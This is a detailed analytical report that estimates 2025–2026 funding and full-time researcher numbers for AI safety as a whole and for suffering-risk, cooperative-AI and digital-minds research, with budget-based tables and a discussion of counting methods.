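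Money that companies give to outside researchers should be counted where the researchers spend it. Anthropic supported the 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* and later arranged for Eleos AI to assess one of its models. The digital-minds estimates already include Eleos's expenditure, so counting any payment from Anthropic to Eleos as company spending would count it twice. Fellows' stipends, however, are not in any charity's accounts, so they belong in the company's total.

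Anthropic matches some of its employees' donations to charity, which could complicate future estimates. Rijo reports a $2.0 billion charge for this programme in a single quarter, more than all the AI safety funding Manifund expects for 2026. The charge doesn't show which charities will receive the money or when they will spend it, so a compiler should count the money only once it appears in the recipients' accounts.

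### Should company research enter the total?

The case for including in-house research is that it produces findings like any other research. Outsiders often can't do the same work, because they can't look inside a company's unreleased models. A total that excluded in-house research would understate the effort going into a question by leaving out some of the researchers with the best access to the evidence.

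One reason to leave out research paid for inside AI companies is that the companies decide what to study. A company can end a programme when its priorities change, and it has commercial reasons to prefer some questions to others. Suleyman's essay shows how widely leaders of these companies can disagree. Companies can also abandon their promises. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that in early 2026 Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its safety policy, which was not to train a model unless adequate safeguards were already assured. The Week reports that some critics accuse companies of "ethics-washing", meaning that they hire philosophers mainly to look responsible. A suspect motive doesn't make a finding false, but it is a reason to worry about which findings a company chooses to publish.

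Donors also can't pay for more of this research or redirect it. A foundation that wants another study of AI's legal status has to find a university or nonprofit to do it. But company research can make a donation less valuable by answering the question the donor planned to fund. For example, an outside group that planned to test whether Claude reports its own states accurately might find that Anthropic had already done so. Companies are much less likely to duplicate a study of how courts should treat AI systems.

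Company research is best listed separately, in full-time equivalents as well as dollars, because a dollar total alone makes it look too important next to nonprofit work. Anthropic's average compensation cost per employee would pay for ten fellows on the highest Digital Sentience Consortium stipend of 2025.

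## How many full-time researchers work on each agenda

In 2025, probably 7 to 17 full-time equivalents outside AI companies worked on suffering-risk research, 17 to 35 on cooperative AI and 20 to 45 on digital minds. The most detailed count of AI safety as a whole comes to about 1,100. These figures are rough because few of the organisations involved publish how their staff divide their time.

### Ways of counting people

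Staff pages are the easiest source to check, but they list many people who aren't full-time researchers. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists six trustees, two support contractors, research affiliates and its summer fellows alongside its staff. One of its researchers is also studying for a master's degree. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), but is still on the page as a trustee.

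Old staff pages can also lead to double counting. A past version of the Center on Long-Term Risk page lists a community manager who came from the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), so anyone who combined it with an even older CRS page would count that person twice. Staff pages leave out researchers whom an organisation pays through grants, which is a serious gap for any funder.

Surveys can reach those people, but people who are only interested in the topic also answer them. For example, 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 166 people at a conference on the science of consciousness, 67 percent of whom thought machines could definitely or probably be conscious, now or in the future. A headcount survey at the same conference would find many people with views on digital minds but far fewer who work on the subject full-time.

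Counting paper authors tends to exaggerate the amount of work, because most authors also do other things. A 2023 report on whether AI systems could be conscious had 19 authors. If each spent a month on it, the total was equivalent to about 1.6 people working full-time for a year. But counting authors also misses anyone who hasn't published yet.

Most published figures for the three agendas are informed guesses by people who know the field. These guesses can include researchers whom no list covers, but they tend to miss people outside the guesser's own circle, and the guesser often doesn't say whether part-time workers count.

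### The field as a whole

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked in technical AI safety in September 2025, and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, or 400 in total. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) also estimates a total of about 400, up from an earlier estimate of 300.

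McAleese included organisations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contribute significantly to it, whether through research, governance or advocacy. McAleese used an AI search tool to help find them, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. Where an organisation also did other work, McAleese guessed what fraction of its people worked on AI safety.

Some headcounts are too high. The training and research organisation Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence appears with 25, but a researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Correcting both would remove 29 to 59 people, at most about 5 percent of the total.

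The omissions are probably larger. A technical safety researcher pointed out that the analysis counts people who work at AI safety organisations, not people who work on AI safety. Many academics do such research without using the label, and the list covers few Chinese institutes. McAleese agreed with the first point and gave the example of a language-model researcher who divides their time between safety and other subjects, whom the count leaves out entirely.

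The same rule works badly for the three small agendas. CLR has a row, with five people, but the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), Eleos AI and CRS do not. Adding up the relevant rows would show almost nobody working on digital minds, because the closest entry is five people at Rethink Priorities, whose research topics are not listed.

No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. In McAleese's model, technical staff grows by 21 percent a year, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of research directions, puts the field's growth at around 20 percent. At 20 percent, 1,100 people in September 2025 would grow to 1,320 by September 2026. This is an extrapolation, and some of the past growth may come from compilers finding organisations they had missed.

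Newer guesses still leave the number uncertain. As of June 2026, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, by the career guide 80,000 Hours, says that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that the numbers for many other risks are "in the tens". Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, but not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, meaning AI systems with the wrong goals. He says 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates, which were unpublished at the time.

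McAleese's figure of 1,100 is better for comparing named organisations, since anyone can inspect and correct the rows. Todd's range may be closer to the size of the whole field, because it can include people in ordinary universities and companies. Birnbaum's "few thousand" is consistent with Todd's range.

### Suffering risk

80,000 Hours reported in September 2022 that fewer than 50 people were working explicitly on s-risks, though the page shows no date. This figure is a headcount, not full-time equivalents. CLR budgeted more for gross salaries alone in 2022 than for all its staff costs in 2025, so it has probably shrunk since then.

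Arb Research doesn't estimate the number of s-risk researchers, because it sorts work by technical approach. CLR's subjects appear under other headings. For example, safe Pareto improvements come under multi-agent research, and inoculation prompting comes under methods for training models.

McAleese's figure of five people at CLR can be checked against the charity's 2025 budget, which allowed about $1.10 million for staff and $1.97 million in total. The table shows both sums divided by different headcounts.

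| People at CLR | Staff cost per person ($ thousand) | Total cost per person ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 221 | 395 |
| 8 | 138 | 247 |
| 11 | 100 | 179 |
| 14 | 79 | 141 |

If the staff numbered five, each would cost $221,000 in pay, taxes and pensions. That seems too much for a charity whose staff had taken voluntary pay cuts two years earlier, and it is well above the $125,000 that the Digital Sentience Consortium offered its best-paid fellows in 2025. The total cost would be $395,000 per person, about what McAleese allowed for a safety researcher at Google DeepMind in 2023. Five is therefore almost certainly too low for the whole staff, though it could be right for the researchers alone.

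With eleven people, the total cost per person would be $179,000, almost the same as CLR's cost per staff member in 2024. The true number of people could be somewhat higher, since CLR planned to spend much less on offices in 2025. It could also be lower, because several people left and CLR may not have spent its whole staff budget. A range of 8 to 14 people seems reasonable.

Not all of CLR's staff do research. Its older staff page lists a community manager, a director of operations and an operations associate. Subtracting three people for such roles leaves 5 to 11 researchers, which puts McAleese's figure at the bottom of the range. The full budget comes to $179,000 to $395,000 per researcher, including support staff, office and computing costs. The upper end looks high for a charity, so the number of researchers is more likely to be in the middle of the 5 to 11 range than at the bottom.

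CRS is harder to count because its staff page and budget imply different team sizes. It had seven people by the end of 2025, but its $200,000 budget for 2026 allowed for only three full-time equivalents. That is at most $67,000 each, which is low but plausible. The team had three members for most of 2025, so one to three full-time equivalents is a fair estimate for that year.

Summer fellows and grant recipients add a little more. Eight fellows working two months each, for example, come to 1.3 full-time equivalents. If all such people add one to three full-time equivalents, the total for suffering-risk research is 7 to 17.

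This range includes everyone doing research at CLR, whatever the subject. Under the strictest content rule, which includes only work on broad s-risk strategy, CLR would contribute about one full-time researcher.

### Cooperative AI

CAIF had six employees in 2024. Its running costs that year were about $158,000 per employee, which is plausible for a small charity that also runs events. More than half of its total expenditure went to people who worked elsewhere, so the total divided by six ($368,000) is not a meaningful cost per employee.

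The people CAIF funds greatly outnumber its staff. It awarded full funding to eight doctoral fellows, and its grants supported work at a dozen or so laboratories and institutes. Spread over their terms, the grants came to $1.18 million in 2025. The cost per researcher varies a lot, for example between a doctoral student in Bonn and a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. CAIF's grant for the first postdoctoral researcher at Oxford's Foerster Lab was roughly $70,000 to $105,000 a year, depending on whether it covered two or three years of work. At $75,000 to $150,000 per person, the 2025 grants would pay for the equivalent of 8 to 16 full-time researchers.

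Including the six employees and eight fellows, CAIF pays for between 22 and 30 people. Its staff page lists about a quarter of them, or fewer.

The largest group with other funding is probably Vincent Conitzer's, which McAleese lists with eight people under "multi-agent alignment". The only other entry in that category is the startup Softmax, with three. Conitzer's group may spend part of its time on other subjects, and CAIF's grant of $100,000 a year probably pays for about one of its members.

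Arb Research gives a staffing estimate for each of six multi-agent research agendas in its review of work published between the end of November 2024 and the end of November 2025.

| Multi-agent agenda | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Theory of how several AI systems interact | 10 |
| Tools for testing and aligning several AI systems | 10–15 |
| Fitting AI to people's existing practices and institutions | 5 |
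| Deriving AI's values from a social contract | 5–10 |
| Taking account of different people's and cultures' values | 5–15 |
| Aligning whole institutions, markets or cultures that include AI | 5–10 |
| **Sum of the rows** | **40–65** |

The sum is a poor estimate of the number of full-time researchers in cooperative AI. The first two agendas closely fit the definition of the field, but much of the work in the others concerns whose values a single AI system should follow. The same person can also appear under several agendas. Of the nine researchers named under tools, seven are also named under theory, including Conitzer and Lewis Hammond of CAIF.

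If Arb Research divided these people's time between the two agendas, the first two rows add up to 20 to 25 full-time equivalents. If it counted them in full under both, the real number could be as low as 10. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so a difference of five people means little. A commenter from AE Studio, a company in the field, found that the review's entry on its work gave invented titles to three real publications. That error doesn't directly affect the staffing figures, but it suggests that some entries were barely checked.

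The next table gives a separate 2025 estimate based on CAIF's funding and Conitzer's group. The low column assumes that two of CAIF's staff did research, that the doctoral fellows spent half the year on cooperative AI, and that Conitzer's group spent half its time on it. The high column assumes that four of CAIF's staff did research and that everyone else worked on cooperative AI full-time. Both columns subtract one person from Conitzer's group to avoid counting CAIF's grant twice.

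| Full-time equivalents in 2025 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| CAIF's own researchers | 2 | 4 |
| CAIF's doctoral fellows | 4 | 8 |
| Researchers on CAIF's grants | 8 | 16 |
| Conitzer's group, not paid by CAIF | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **17** | **35** |

The range overlaps with Arb Research's 20 to 25, although the two cover slightly different work. Arb Research looks only at technical safety, while CAIF also funds projects on subjects such as humanitarian negotiation. Dividing the low and high spending estimates for 2025 by the corresponding headcounts gives $149,000 and $103,000 per person. Both are plausible for a field that employs many doctoral students, so the spending and headcount estimates are at least consistent, though they share some grant data.

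The total could still be too high if some fellows belong to laboratories that also have grants. It could be too low because it leaves out Softmax and every university group without CAIF money except Conitzer's. Economists and computer scientists have studied cooperation between self-interested agents for decades, and including them would make the total many times larger.

### Digital minds

The 80,000 Hours article dates its estimate of "a few dozen people" to early 2024 in the summary and mid-2024 in the main text. The difference matters little, since both dates are before Eleos launched.

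Some of these people also work on other subjects, such as AI policy. If "a few dozen" meant 36 people, for example, with half working on the subject full time and half spending a quarter of their time on it, they would amount to 22.5 full-time equivalents.

The group is mixed, as the list of people 80,000 Hours suggests contacting shows. Later versions of the article name two people at Eleos, one at Rethink Priorities and three academics, along with Kyle Fish at Anthropic and Joe Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy. Fish should be counted as company staff. Carlsmith has since moved to Anthropic, so if he is counted at all, he should be too.

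Arb Research excludes "AI rights" from its scope, though it lists model welfare among Anthropic's safety teams.

Eleos paid $224,897 in wages in 2024. If this went to the two people named by 80,000 Hours, each received about $112,000, which is credible for an organisation that existed for only part of the year. If Eleos spent the same share of its budget on pay in 2025, at $125,000 per person, the low and high estimates of its expenditure imply two to eight full-time equivalents.

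The part of Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations budget that went to digital minds would pay for another two or three full-time researchers at $125,000 to $150,000 per person. McAleese gives a figure of five for the organisation, but that counts its work on AI safety, so the two figures needn't agree.

Researchers at university centres often count as less than one full-time equivalent because they work part-time or also study other subjects. New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy advertised one full-time and one part-time post in early 2026. If the part-time scholar works half the week and both people divide their time equally between animals and AI, the two hires add only 0.75 full-time equivalents of digital-minds research. The centre's director, Jeff Sebo, and Jonathan Birch at the London School of Economics also write about animals, so each counts as only a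 fraction of a full-time digital-minds researcher.

Staff and budget data account for only 4 to 11 full-time equivalents at the two best-documented organisations, and the rest of any total depends on informed guesses. The highest is Birnbaum's limit of 50 full-time workers in 2026, which leaves roughly 45 after subtracting about four people for Anthropic's team. Converting "a few dozen" into full-time work and removing Fish and other company staff gives a lower figure of about 20. That figure is more likely to be too low for 2025 than too high, because the field has grown since early 2024.

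### Ranges and shares of the field

The next table compares the estimates with McAleese's total and with a total of 3,000, which is one possible reading of Todd's "thousands".

| Agenda, 2025 | Full-time equivalents | Percentage of 1,100 | Percentage of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering risk | 7–17 | 0.6–1.5 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Cooperative AI | 17–35 | 1.5–3.2 | 0.6–1.2 |
| Digital minds | 20–45 | 1.8–4.1 | 0.7–1.5 |

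The digital-minds percentages are ratios rather than shares of the 1,100. All the percentages are slightly too low for a comparison of nonprofit and academic work, because McAleese's total includes about 110 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Removing them would raise each percentage by about a tenth. Removing advocates and other non-researchers would raise the percentages further, but McAleese's categories don't cleanly separate them from researchers.

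The percentages of 3,000 have the opposite bias. A total that large must include many people who work on AI safety in ordinary university departments or under another job title, while the counts for the three agendas mostly cover people with a specialist employer or funder. A search of universities thorough enough to find 3,000 safety researchers would probably also find more people working on cooperation between AI agents and on machine consciousness, but few more s-risk researchers, because hardly anyone outside CLR and CRS calls their work s-risk research.
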